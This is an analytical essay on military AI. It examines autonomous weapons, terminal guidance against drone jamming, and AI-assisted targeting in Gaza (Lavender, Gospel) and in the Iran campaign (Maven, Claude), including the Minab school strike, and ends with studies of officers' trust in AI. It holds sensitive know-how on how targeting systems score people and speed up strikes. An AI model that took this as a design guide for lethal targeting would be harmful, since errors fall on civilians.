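David Petraeus, who commanded American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan and then ran the CIA, said armed forces would have AI staff officers within four years. He also expected the beginnings of autonomous systems made up of other autonomous systems. He was speaking to the investor Finn Murphy on the podcast *Forecast2050*, in an interview that Mondo, a Montenegrin news site, dates to 8 October 2026.

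Press reports of this forecast add that AI would direct sensors and weapons with little or no human involvement. Petraeus gave that description in a May interview with CNBC, according to Capital's *Fost șef CIA*, a Romanian report. He described autonomous sensors that send what they detect to a central command system, which then directs the weapons.

Petraeus gave a more concrete example at a summit held by NDTV. An AI agent monitors a picture of the airspace that other software assembles from radar and acoustic sensor data. When it detects an incoming drone, it chooses and launches an interceptor, which completes the attack by itself. Petraeus said the human would be "on the loop" because a human helps develop the system. But someone who only helped write the software cannot stop an attack, and so is out of the loop.

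Petraeus's best-known sentence, "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose", comes from *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn't ready for it*, an essay he wrote with Flanagan in *Foreign Affairs*. They also expect autonomous systems to form units the size of platoons or even battalions. Their recommendations are more careful than these predictions. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, they say commanders should set the area, time limit, permitted targets and conditions for breaking off before launch, and plan for what the machines do when communications fail. The essay also holds that life-and-death decisions should remain essentially human, especially in democracies, as Kurir's *Bivši šef CIA otkrio šta nas čeka 2030* reports.

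The prediction and the recommendations are compatible if a commander approves the mission in advance and no one approves each strike. Directive 3000.09 already allows this in principle, within limits of time and area. But a commander who sets those limits at dawn cannot know that a targeted truck will be carrying wounded men by noon. According to Kurir, Petraeus and Flanagan concede that oversight gets harder when machines decide faster than anyone can review.

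Much of the delay that Petraeus complains about has little to do with ethical rules. In another Hvylya report, he and Flanagan argue that the Pentagon's Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems by mid-2025 but delivered hundreds, without a concept for fighting with them. They warn that without new doctrine, the United States will get "autonomous trinkets instead of autonomous warfare". The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command might address part of this complaint. On The Washington Roundtable, a podcast, Petraeus also blamed vested interests that protect crewed aircraft and the factories that build them, a problem that cutting safety tests would not solve.

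Petraeus also has business interests. The Forum with Becky Quick's *Inside the Future of Warfare with General David H. Petraeus* introduces him as a partner at KKR, an investment firm, and chairman of its Global Institute and its Middle East business. KKR has made money from defence before. It bought the German radar maker Hensoldt in 2017 and floated it on the stock market in 2020. He may therefore gain from higher military spending, though he doesn't just tell governments to spend more. In September he told an audience at the House of Lords that no country would gain a lasting advantage just by buying better technology, according to The National's *Ex-CIA chief David Petraeus warns US has technology but no strategy* (2026).

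He does not welcome everything he predicts. In Axios' *Automated war* (2019), he warned that "we might be doomed" if technology started making big decisions on its own, and he told the NDTV summit that autonomous interception raises "enormous ethical issues".

Some evidence casts doubt on his date. According to Military Strategy Magazine, experiments at the US Army War College found that LLMs lacked reliable calculation, real geospatial reasoning and dependable long-term memory. A staff officer needs all three. But models have been improving quickly, so these results are better evidence about the models tested than about those of 2030. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the first version of the directive, also expects the pace of war to strain human limits, but he told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that this might take several decades.

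### Jamming and the last few hundred metres

The best practical argument for autonomy comes from the war in Ukraine. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by radio, watching video from its camera. The link tends to fail near the end of the flight, when the drone drops low, hills or buildings block the signal, and the target's jammer is closest. The pilot then loses the video when precise steering matters most.

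Terminal guidance is software that takes over for this last stretch. The pilot finds a vehicle, marks it on the screen and commits to the attack. The software then follows the marked shape from one video frame to the next and steers towards it, even if the link is lost.

Suppose a drone pilot with a working link hits the target 70 per cent of the time, but jamming cuts the link in three attacks out of four. The overall hit rate is then 0.25 × 0.70, or about 18 per cent. If guidance software steers as well as the pilot and needs no link after the target is marked, the rate returns to 70 per cent. Without jamming, the software would not raise the hit rate.

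The published estimates are close to this example. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, wrote in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, so that one or two could do the work of eight or nine. The lower figure is plausible, given that Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence institute, estimated the same year that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian attack drones failed to reach their targets.

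These are estimates by people close to the war, not results of a controlled trial. Such a trial would have the same crews fly the same drones against the same jamming, with and without the software. In the field, better crews may get the better drones and use them on easier targets, such as a lone vehicle on open ground. Manufacturers also have a reason to quote their best results, and a tank counted as a "hit" may still be able to drive away. Terminal guidance very probably helps against jamming, since the mechanism is simple and both armies use it, but these estimates don't establish a fourfold or fivefold gain.

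Even if the figures are right, they support less than they seem to, because US policy treats a drone that finishes an attack on a vehicle its pilot chose as only semi-autonomous, like the Javelin, and doesn't require senior review for it.

The argument for autonomous weapons starts with jamming. If jamming cuts the link before the pilot finds a target, the drone must search by itself, fly home or crash. Adevărul's *Un nou tip de război se derulează în Ucraina*, a Romanian summary of the *Foreign Affairs* essay, reports that systems that operate independently from launch exist only in early forms, while about 200,000 remotely controlled drones are launched in Ukraine each month. RUSI's *The Future of War*, a podcast with Petraeus, attributes nearly 90 per cent of Russia's killed and wounded at the front to unmanned systems. Most of those systems have human pilots, so the figure shows how deadly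 cheap drones are, not how much autonomy adds.

Both armies also counter jamming with drones that trail a thin optical fibre. The fibre carries the pilot's commands, and radio jamming cannot affect it. It limits range, adds weight and can snag, so it won't replace autonomy everywhere, but where it works, a human can control the drone to the end of its flight.

### Missiles and swarms

Navies accepted automatic fire decades ago because anti-ship missiles can leave a crew very little time to respond. A missile that skims the waves may come over a ship's horizon about 25 km away. At 300 metres per second, it arrives in a little over 80 seconds, and a missile three times as fast arrives in under 30. In that time the crew must detect it, identify it and hit it, perhaps more than once. A gun like the Phalanx has a range of only a couple of kilometres, which even the slower missile covers in a few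 seconds.

In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew had left the ship's Phalanx gun in standby. Nobody knows whether it would have stopped the missiles, but it could not protect the ship unless the crew noticed the attack in time to switch it on.

Drone swarms create the same problem at lower speed. If 20 drones arrive within a minute and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the operator can deal with only six of them. Michael Hiatt of Epirus told a September 2026 panel that officers on the ground worry about running out of interceptors (Barrett, 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*). He wants humans to start in the loop and eventually move out of it. His company sells directed-energy weapons for use against swarms, so he would benefit if armed forces agreed. As a middle course,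 the operator could approve fire on the whole swarm at once. One decision would then cover all 20 shots, and a human would still have chosen a specific group of targets.

Automatic fire is acceptable here partly because time is short, and partly because an incoming missile is small, fast and headed for the ship, so it resembles few innocent things and has nobody aboard to kill. The directive's exemptions for supervised defensive weapons reflect this by excluding people as targets. The 90-second missile scenario that Emil Michael put to Anthropic belongs to the same narrow class of cases. It cannot justify a drone that hunts infantry through a village, where a man with a shovel may look like a man with a rifle.

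### What speed is worth when the target is wrong

Removing human approval saves a lot of time only if the approval was causing most of the delay. If analysts take 40 minutes to find and check a target and a commander takes one minute to approve it, dropping the approval makes the attack about 2 per cent faster. But against a missile that arrives in 30 seconds, a one-minute approval would come too late.

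Most of the time saved in ordinary operations therefore comes from staff work, which an army could speed up with AI without owning an autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* finds that AI can shorten decisions from days to minutes and that smaller, faster staffs produce better options. It says humans should still verify the AI's recommendations and take over if networks fail.

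Faster targeting also produces more mistakes if the error rate stays the same. If software proposes 50 targets a day, one in 20 is wrong, and the army attacks them all, it attacks two or three wrong targets a day. At 1,000 targets a day, it attacks 50 wrong ones. To keep the number at two or three, the error rate would have to fall to one in 400. Paul-Simon Handy of the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, told a conference in Kigali that states should resist the belief that faster decisions are always better, according to KT Press' *The Four Foundations Africa Needs to Build Its Own Intelligent Systems* (2026). He also warned against "just giving human legitimacy to machine decisions".

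Haste can mislead people too. In July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* had a few minutes to identify an approaching aircraft, mistook it for an Iranian fighter and shot it down. It was an airliner, and all 290 people aboard died. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending, while the ship's combat system correctly recorded that it was climbing. That discrepancy supports the case for automation, but the software had not identified the aircraft as an airliner, and more time would have helped the crew do so.

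Petraeus himself gives reasons to doubt that acting faster than the enemy is enough to win. He told the House of Lords audience that the war with Iran had exposed the limits of superior American military power, particularly when objectives are unclear. Petraeus and Flanagan also write, according to Hvylya, that no algorithm can determine whether a strike serves the strategy or creates more enemies than it removes.

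### The claim that machines would spare civilians

Supporters of autonomy also have a moral reply. Ferguson (2025), in the *Texas National Security Review*, cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who has long argued that machines could behave more ethically than soldiers. One reason is that a machine has no life to protect. A soldier who sees a figure reach into a coat may shoot because waiting could be fatal, but an army can let a robot wait and accept the risk of losing it.

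A machine that can wait gives everyone more time to identify an unknown figure. This is a better argument than the usual one about precision, because a precise weapon hits what its software has chosen, which helps civilians only if the choice is right.

Arkin's humanitarian argument is hard to reconcile with the case for speed, however. His robot spares civilians because it can hold its fire, while Caine's advice and Petraeus's prediction both emphasize acting first. If a commander programs the robot to shoot before an enemy robot can, the army loses most of the benefit Arkin describes. Armed forces could use robots that hold their fire in towns and faster ones against missiles, but then the humanitarian argument and the speed argument support different weapons.

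### Does an arms race justify haste?

Finally, the advocates argue that the United States cannot set the pace of automation alone. Milley expects other countries' armed forces to become as robotic as America's, according to Axios' *One-third of U.S. military could be robotic, Milley predicts* (2024). If a rival automates and the United States does not, American troops may have to fight faster weapons with slower ones.

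Whether this justifies haste depends on how each side ranks the possible outcomes. Suppose each side's preferences, from best to worst, are to automate alone, for both to hold back, for both to automate, and to hold back alone. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by automating no matter what the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back.

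But a side might want both to hold back even if it could be the only one to automate, because its own machines could start a war by mistake. Petraeus and Flanagan share this worry about escalation, and warn of an exchange "that no human commander intended or authorized". A side with that preference would hold back if it could trust the other to do the same, so the main problem would be a lack of trust, which rushing makes worse.

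In an essay that CNAS (2018) republished, Scharre compares this with stock markets, where trading algorithms react to one another faster than people can follow. Exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too quickly, but two armies at war have no higher authority to order a halt. He wrote in Foreign Affairs (2024) that competition would probably lead to war fought at machine speed and beyond human control, but that governments could still agree on practical limits short of a ban.

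A serious objection to a treaty is that nobody could check whether countries complied. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may differ only in a line of code that requires a human's approval, and a software update can remove that line overnight. The objection is weaker against restraint at home, because a country can test its own weapons properly without trusting its rival.

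Fear of falling behind can also rest on bad information. Around 1960, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, when the Soviets had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. In 2017, Senator Peters cited Russian plans for weapons that would pick their own targets, yet nine years later human pilots still fly most of the drones in Ukraine. Caine is right that this is changing, and a rival that starts slowly can speed up later.

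Even in a real race, some kinds of haste would make more sense than others. Better jammers, interceptors and drones with terminal guidance would protect American troops against an enemy's autonomous weapons, and none of them requires letting a machine decide which people to kill. An army that copies an unreliable weapon because its enemy has one also gets the weapon's faults, and its own troops will usually be closest to it.

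## What has AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran shown?

In Gaza from October 2023, and in the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, software proposed targets and people approved them. The Israeli and American militaries both say they kept a human in charge of the final decision, the safeguard that Bradley and Cooper promise. The value of that safeguard depends on how much the person could check.

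### How Lavender and Gospel reportedly work

Israel has published little about its targeting software, so most of what outsiders know comes from journalists. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender proposes people, according to NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI*. Both search surveillance feeds, communications data and older databases. Arab News names two related systems, Fire Factory, which helps plan strikes, and Where's Daddy, which reportedly alerted officers when a listed person entered his home.

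Israeli analysts once produced about 50 targets a year, but with the AI system Gospel they reportedly produced as many as 100 a day. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli army until January 2023, made this comparison about the fighting of May 2021, so the increase came before the present war.

The fullest account of Lavender is an investigation that the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war spoke to him anonymously. By their account, Lavender starts from people the army already regards as members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learns which features they share, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often. It then gives nearly every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100. People who score above a threshold go on a list of possible targets,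 which at one point held about 37,000 names.

The army chooses the threshold, and a lower one produces more names but usually a larger share of mistakes. The starting list also affects the results. If it includes clerks in a Hamas-run ministry, the software will look for more people like them. Mysyshyn raised a similar problem at the September hearing in Washington, saying that if people build a system on the assumption that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target, AI will not correct it.

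### Twenty seconds a name

The officers told Abraham that the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent belonged to people with links to Hamas. One officer said he then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the person was a man. The militant groups have no women in their fighting ranks, so a woman's name meant the software had made a mistake.

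That check would not catch the mistake if Lavender flagged a male rescue worker whose calls resembled a militant's, or a man who had been given a militant's old phone. The officers said Lavender made both kinds of error.

At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes each, about 30 people could review them in the same 26 shifts. An army at war could have found 30 people, so if the officer's account is typical, the army chose to keep the reviews short even though the length of the list didn't require it.

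If the 10 per cent error rate held for Lavender's whole list, about 3,700 people were on it wrongly. Gaza had about 2.2 million residents, so the system would still have correctly left out more than 99.8 per cent of those who were not militants. But militants are a small part of the population, and even a tiny error rate among everyone else is enough to make a tenth of the list wrong. Any system that searches a whole population for a few people has this problem. A reviewer therefore has to look for evidence the software did not use.

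The 10 per cent figure measures only whether a listed person had links to Hamas. It doesn't measure whether he was a lawful target or was at home when the bomb fell, and it doesn't count the people around him. The officers said that early in the war, commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on one junior militant, so by their account many civilians could have died even when Lavender had identified the right man. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, told the September hearing that if commanders decide a given level of civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within a framework that humans have set.

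The Israeli army disputed much of this. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives whom soldiers may attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and weigh the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians.

Part of this dispute is about words, since a database that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants could fit either description. The denial about prediction is harder to accept, because in February 2023 an officer from Israel's signals-intelligence unit told an audience at Tel Aviv University about software that took known militants and searched for others like them. The evidence on how long reviews lasted is thinner. The figure of 20 seconds comes from one anonymous officer, though others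 also described cursory checks. A rule requiring independent examination does not show that people followed it. The army's logs could probably settle the matter if they record when reviewers opened and approved each name.

### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

American planners used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The system combines more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. Machine-learning models identify objects and give each possible target a confidence score. After someone confirms a target, the system suggests weapons and ranks ways to attack, and a person gives final approval, according to NDTV.

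*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

Claude's role in this is unclear. NDTV describes it as central to Maven, but Project Maven was finding objects in drone footage years before LLMs were widely used, so other models must have done that work at first. An LLM could plausibly summarise reports, compare possible targets with the aims of the operation and rank them. If Claude only ranked sites that analysts had entered, its mistakes would mostly have been in the ranking, but if it also proposed sites, it could have added a target that no analyst had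 thought of.

Kane and Chaudhry worry about the models' reliability. They cite HalluLens, a test in which leading models hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. Those figures are not error rates for targeting, because the test dates from 2025 and asks models to recall facts from memory, whereas planners gave Maven intelligence records. Even with records, though, a model will give a false answer if the record it relies on is false.

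Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools" without naming any. He said they let commanders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He also said humans would always have the final say on what to shoot, "what not to shoot, and when to shoot", but did not say how long they would have to decide or what information they would see on the screen.

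### What one target every 86 seconds means

A pace of 1,000 targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Kane and Chaudhry also cite the book *Project Maven* for a figure of 5,000 targets in a day, or one every 17 seconds. That is about 15 times the campaign's average number of daily strikes, so it more likely describes how many targets the system can process than the number of targets American forces attacked.

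A rate of one target every 86 seconds doesn't measure how long someone had to consider each one, because many people can work on different targets at once. Similarly, aircraft may land at a busy airport every 90 seconds even though each approach takes much longer, because several are approaching at the same time.

The time available for each target depends on how many people were working. A thousand targets a day is about 42 an hour, so if each takes one person half an hour, 21 people must be on duty around the clock.

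| Work on each target | People on duty for 1,000 targets a day | People on duty for 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4 | 18 |
| 30 minutes | 21 | 105 |
| 2 hours | 84 | 417 |

Eight-hour shifts would triple the total staff. Even the largest of these numbers is possible for a big military headquarters, so the pace alone does not prove that reviews were careless.

Staff began preparing targets before the attack on 28 February, and could have reviewed some of them weeks earlier. But people involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours, as in past conflicts, to several minutes. That work included judging how each target fitted the operation's aims.

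To calculate the real review time, an outsider would need to know how many analysts, lawyers and commanders reviewed targets, how many hours they worked, and how many targets they had finished before the war. The share of proposals they rejected would also help, since reviewers who reject almost nothing are either receiving excellent proposals or not really checking them. Public accounts of the campaign include none of these figures.

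When only one person can do a step, however, the rate at which targets arrive limits the time for each. A single commander who personally approved all 1,000 targets during those 24 hours, without sleeping, would have had an average of 86 seconds per target. Central Command's civilian-harm team, which had been cut from ten people to one, would have needed about 62 eight-hour days to spend half an hour on each target. Cooper's promise therefore depends a good deal on how many people share the decisions.

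### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and its grounds. The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iran, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

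The best-supported death toll for the Minab school strike is about 155. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, but the state broadcaster later put the total at 155, according to Dhaka Tribune's *Iran says Minab school strike death toll 155*. The revised list has 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician. Many reports call the school a girls' school, which is hard to reconcile with that list. The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran cites a local prosecutor's count of 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*, a Vietnamese news report. Bloomberg counts at least 123 children, perhaps because some of them were not pupils.

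An older figure of 168 still appears in the press. In March, Iranian officials gave it as the number of children alone, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Associated Press (2026) reported that doctors at the local hospital estimated they had received at least 108 bodies and warned that this was probably an undercount. Every full count comes from Iranian authorities, who had a reason to publicise the deaths but little reason to reduce their own figure unless the evidence required it. This makes the lower total more credible.

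The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval compound. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) used satellite images to establish that a wall separated the school from the base by 2016. In the images, a football pitch and play markings are visible in 2018, and people are visible in front of the building in December 2025. The school had its own website.

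American targeting records still listed the site as a Guard facility. One analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019, Bloomberg reported, but entered them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff entered the old classification into Maven with other possible targets, and the school was among the recommended targets for the first day. According to a New York Times report that Human Rights Watch cites, Central Command officers set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

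### Did AI contribute?

By mid-September 2026, the United States had not disclosed whether AI played a part in the strike. More than 120 House Democrats had asked the Pentagon in March whether it used Maven to identify the school. On 21 September, Bloomberg reported that officials directly involved in the internal investigation blamed a combination of outdated intelligence, the rush to finalise targets, cuts to civilian-harm staff and over-reliance on Maven's AI by some Central Command personnel.

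This is the best evidence so far that AI contributed, but the officials were anonymous and the Pentagon has not confirmed what they said. Top Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said in October that the investigation was continuing, and press coverage up to late November does not mention the report's release.

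According to the officials, some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. Nobody has explained why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. A person familiar with the work said that, after the strike, the company added a feature that rechecks intelligence for reasons to reject a target, and that the feature had already caught some anomalies.

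According to CNN's sources, the Pentagon's target-development platform did alert users to verify old information again, but commanders who wanted to move quickly ignored the alerts (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). The sources said analysts had updated the records of mobile and more dangerous targets first, leaving fixed sites largely unchecked.

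In Bloomberg's account, people assumed the data were good because no warning appeared, but in CNN's they ignored warnings that did appear. Both accounts could be true, since different people may have used different systems. But the two failures need different remedies. A better warning would help staff who expected one, but it wouldn't stop a commander from overriding it to meet a deadline.

American forces have made a very similar mistake without AI. In May 1999, during the war over Kosovo, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency but got its location wrong, and the databases that should have caught the error still listed the embassy at an old address. So even without Maven, staff could have attacked the school. The AI in Maven may have made the mistake more likely by helping staff handle so many targets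 so fast, and by letting some of them believe that software had checked the data. The published accounts don't show how much difference the AI made.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that AI independently decided to attack. Petraeus went somewhat further in October, saying he believed that a human had decided and "was helped by AI with targeting", according to NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*. He was answering a question about Minab while arguing for more precise AI weapons, and did not claim to know this from the investigation.

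If he is right, the school at Minab was destroyed even though Cooper's assurance held. Bradley wanted confidence that AI would deliver violence only where commanders intend it. That condition was also met in a literal sense, since the missiles seem to have gone where people sent them, but those people were mistaken about the building.

Using software does not excuse an attacker under the law. The UN mission reported on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission found that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The finding is not binding, and a White House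 spokeswoman dismissed it, saying the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

### The September hearing

The day before the UN mission reported, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House group with no power to pass laws, held a hearing on military AI. The hearing opened with a story from Iraq, which Defense News retells. In Kirkuk in 2004, Army squad leader Nick Ellison came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and told his soldiers not to shoot. The men turned out to be a bridegroom's brothers, firing in celebration.

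The story shows what a human can add when he is close enough to see a person's face and willing to wait, but someone approving coordinates from a headquarters can't see a face. The story is also hand-picked, and other soldiers have mistaken panic for guilt and fired.

Chapa, the former officer who studies military ethics, testified that statistical AI systems can fail differently from traditional software because a fairly small change in input can produce a very different result. Programmers write the rules in traditional software, so engineers can usually trace a wrong answer to a particular rule and correct it. A statistical system learns from examples how much weight to give thousands or millions of features. For example, if a system listed anyone who scored 80 or more, a man with a score of 79 could become a possible target because he bought a second-hand phone that raised his score to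 81, even though nothing else about his conduct had changed.

Chapa added that in more complex systems it can be hard to reconstruct afterwards how the software arrived at a recommendation. This is a problem for reviewers as well as investigators, because an analyst who sees a score of 81 but cannot find out that the phone caused it does not know which fact to check. Chapa wanted more AI education across the armed forces, with special training for people who work on targeting and intelligence.

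Chapa's account fits Lavender, as the Israeli officers describe it, better than it fits Minab. The central error at Minab was an old database entry, which a conventional program would have passed on too. Investigators can trace such an error, and apparently they did. If Claude or another model also ranked the school highly, Chapa's worry about reconstruction would apply to that step, but nobody has published the ranking or the reasons for it.

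The Pentagon must report civilian casualties to Congress every year, but the law does not require it to say whether AI contributed. Another witness, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, proposed adding that information to the reports. Feldstein, who also testified, asked how far the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes, and called for reviews of whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets.

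Without such reviews, nobody can say whether AI has made American targeting better or worse. Minab is one error among 13,000 strikes, and people noticed it because so many children died. Other errors may have killed families in houses that no journalist has visited. Even a full count of errors would need to be compared with the errors people make when they find similar targets without AI, under the same time pressure. Feldstein also warned against blaming AI for every problem, because it can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. At Minab, software that compared the old record with a recent satellite image might have prevented the strike on the school.

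### Approved targets and autonomous weapons

Neither war provides much evidence about weapons that choose their own targets. At Minab, a Tomahawk flew to coordinates that people had set before launch, and its software did not classify the school as a naval building. An autonomous weapon would have searched the area with its own sensors, and its success would have depended on what it could recognise at that moment. It might have recognised a playground or mistaken a school bus for a military lorry, and the age of a database entry does not help predict either outcome.

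These cases don't test Selva's objection to putting robots in charge of taking a human life, because in both wars people formally kept that decision. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name told Abraham that he added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. A supporter of autonomy could conclude that an army would lose little by removing him, while an opponent could conclude that it should have given him more time and better information. His testimony doesn't show which conclusion is right, because nobody has compared his results with those of a careful reviewer or of no reviewer at all.

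The cases are relevant to decision-support systems and to the claim that human approval makes them safe. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Arab News that humans will still be responsible for mistakes, but AI will obscure their feeling of being responsible. She thinks this could make them more willing to use force. The accounts from Gaza and Minab are consistent with her view, though time pressure and orders from superiors could explain the same behaviour. Experiments that vary only the machine's advice are a better way to separate these causes.

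Satellite images, the school's website and one analyst's notes from 2019 all contained evidence that the site at Minab had changed. It is unclear whether even a fuller civilian-harm review would have led anyone to notice, but the football pitch there would be easy to see in a recent image. An army could require someone to look at such an image of every fixed target before approving it. At ten minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people.

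## How do cadets and officers respond to advice from a machine?

Few officers speak publicly about autonomous weapons, and those who do may not represent the rest. Researchers have therefore surveyed cadets and mid-career officers, mostly American. Most of these studies measured how much participants trusted a machine, but one also recorded what they did with its advice.

### The aircraft test at West Point

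In May 2025, researchers invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, to take a short aircraft-recognition test, and 236 completed it. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compare them with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. These came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. (Resnick Samotin works at West Point, and Horowitz led the Pentagon office that revised Directive 3000.09 in 2023.)

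Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They did five practice rounds and then ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft and part of the picture hidden. They gave a first answer and, in most rounds, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, after which they could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

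The researchers measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to identify the aircraft. They counted switching to the AI's wrong answer as automation bias and failing to switch to its correct answer as algorithm aversion.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
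| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The second row is the more useful measure of automation bias because it excludes rounds with correct advice, in which nobody could be misled. By that measure, wrong advice misled cadets less than half as often as it did the public. But the cadets made only 20 such mistakes, so their true rate could plausibly be from about 4 to 12 per cent.

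The public's practice score suggests another explanation for the difference. Guessing between two answers gives a score of about 50 per cent, so many members of the public had probably not learned the task, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The public also took the test three years earlier, when few people had used an LLM.

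The 44 per cent figure for algorithm aversion is probably misleading. The 236 cadets had about 520 easier rounds with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with a cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right, received correct advice and kept the same answer would count as having rejected the advice.

If the advice was right in half of the 516 rounds, the cadets switched answers in about 29 of those 258. If they were also as accurate as they had been in practice, their first answer was wrong in about 59 of the 258. By this rough estimate, they accepted good advice about half the time they needed it. They still wasted a lot of it, but the published figures don't establish that they rejected good advice more readily than they accepted bad advice.

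The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers said the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when they said it was still being tested (4.6 per cent). For the public, the two figures were almost the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues treat this as evidence of well-calibrated trust, and caution about untested systems can be valuable. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, notes that Stanislav Petrov was sceptical of the Soviet warning system in 1983 because he knew it was new and untested. But the researchers randomised the advice in the experiment, so the cadets could not judge its accuracy from the label. An officer who relies on such labels depends on whoever certifies the software.

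### What makes officers trust a system

Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed more senior people. In October 2023, nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges completed his main experiment. The services choose many of their generals and admirals from such officers, but the sample does not represent the armed forces as a whole.

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) had each officer read nine scenarios in which the US Army used a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against an equal opponent. The officers rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5. Software randomly varied nine of its features, such as its purpose, its precision and the number of civilians killed, so he could estimate how much each feature changed their trust. He presents the answers as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenarios describe technology used by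 forces at war, so the answers probably show more about trust in battlefield systems.

He converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust). Systems with some human control averaged 0.68 and fully autonomous ones 0.59. Trust was 0.70 at the highest level of precision and 0.59 at the lowest. Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes.

Civilian deaths affected trust the most. Trust was 0.47 when a system killed the most civilians, 0.31 lower than when it killed no more than two. One officer would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers.

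Lushenko emphasises the officers' scepticism, which is clearer in their comments than in their scores. On average, they rated even the fully autonomous systems about 3.4 out of 5, slightly on the trusting side.

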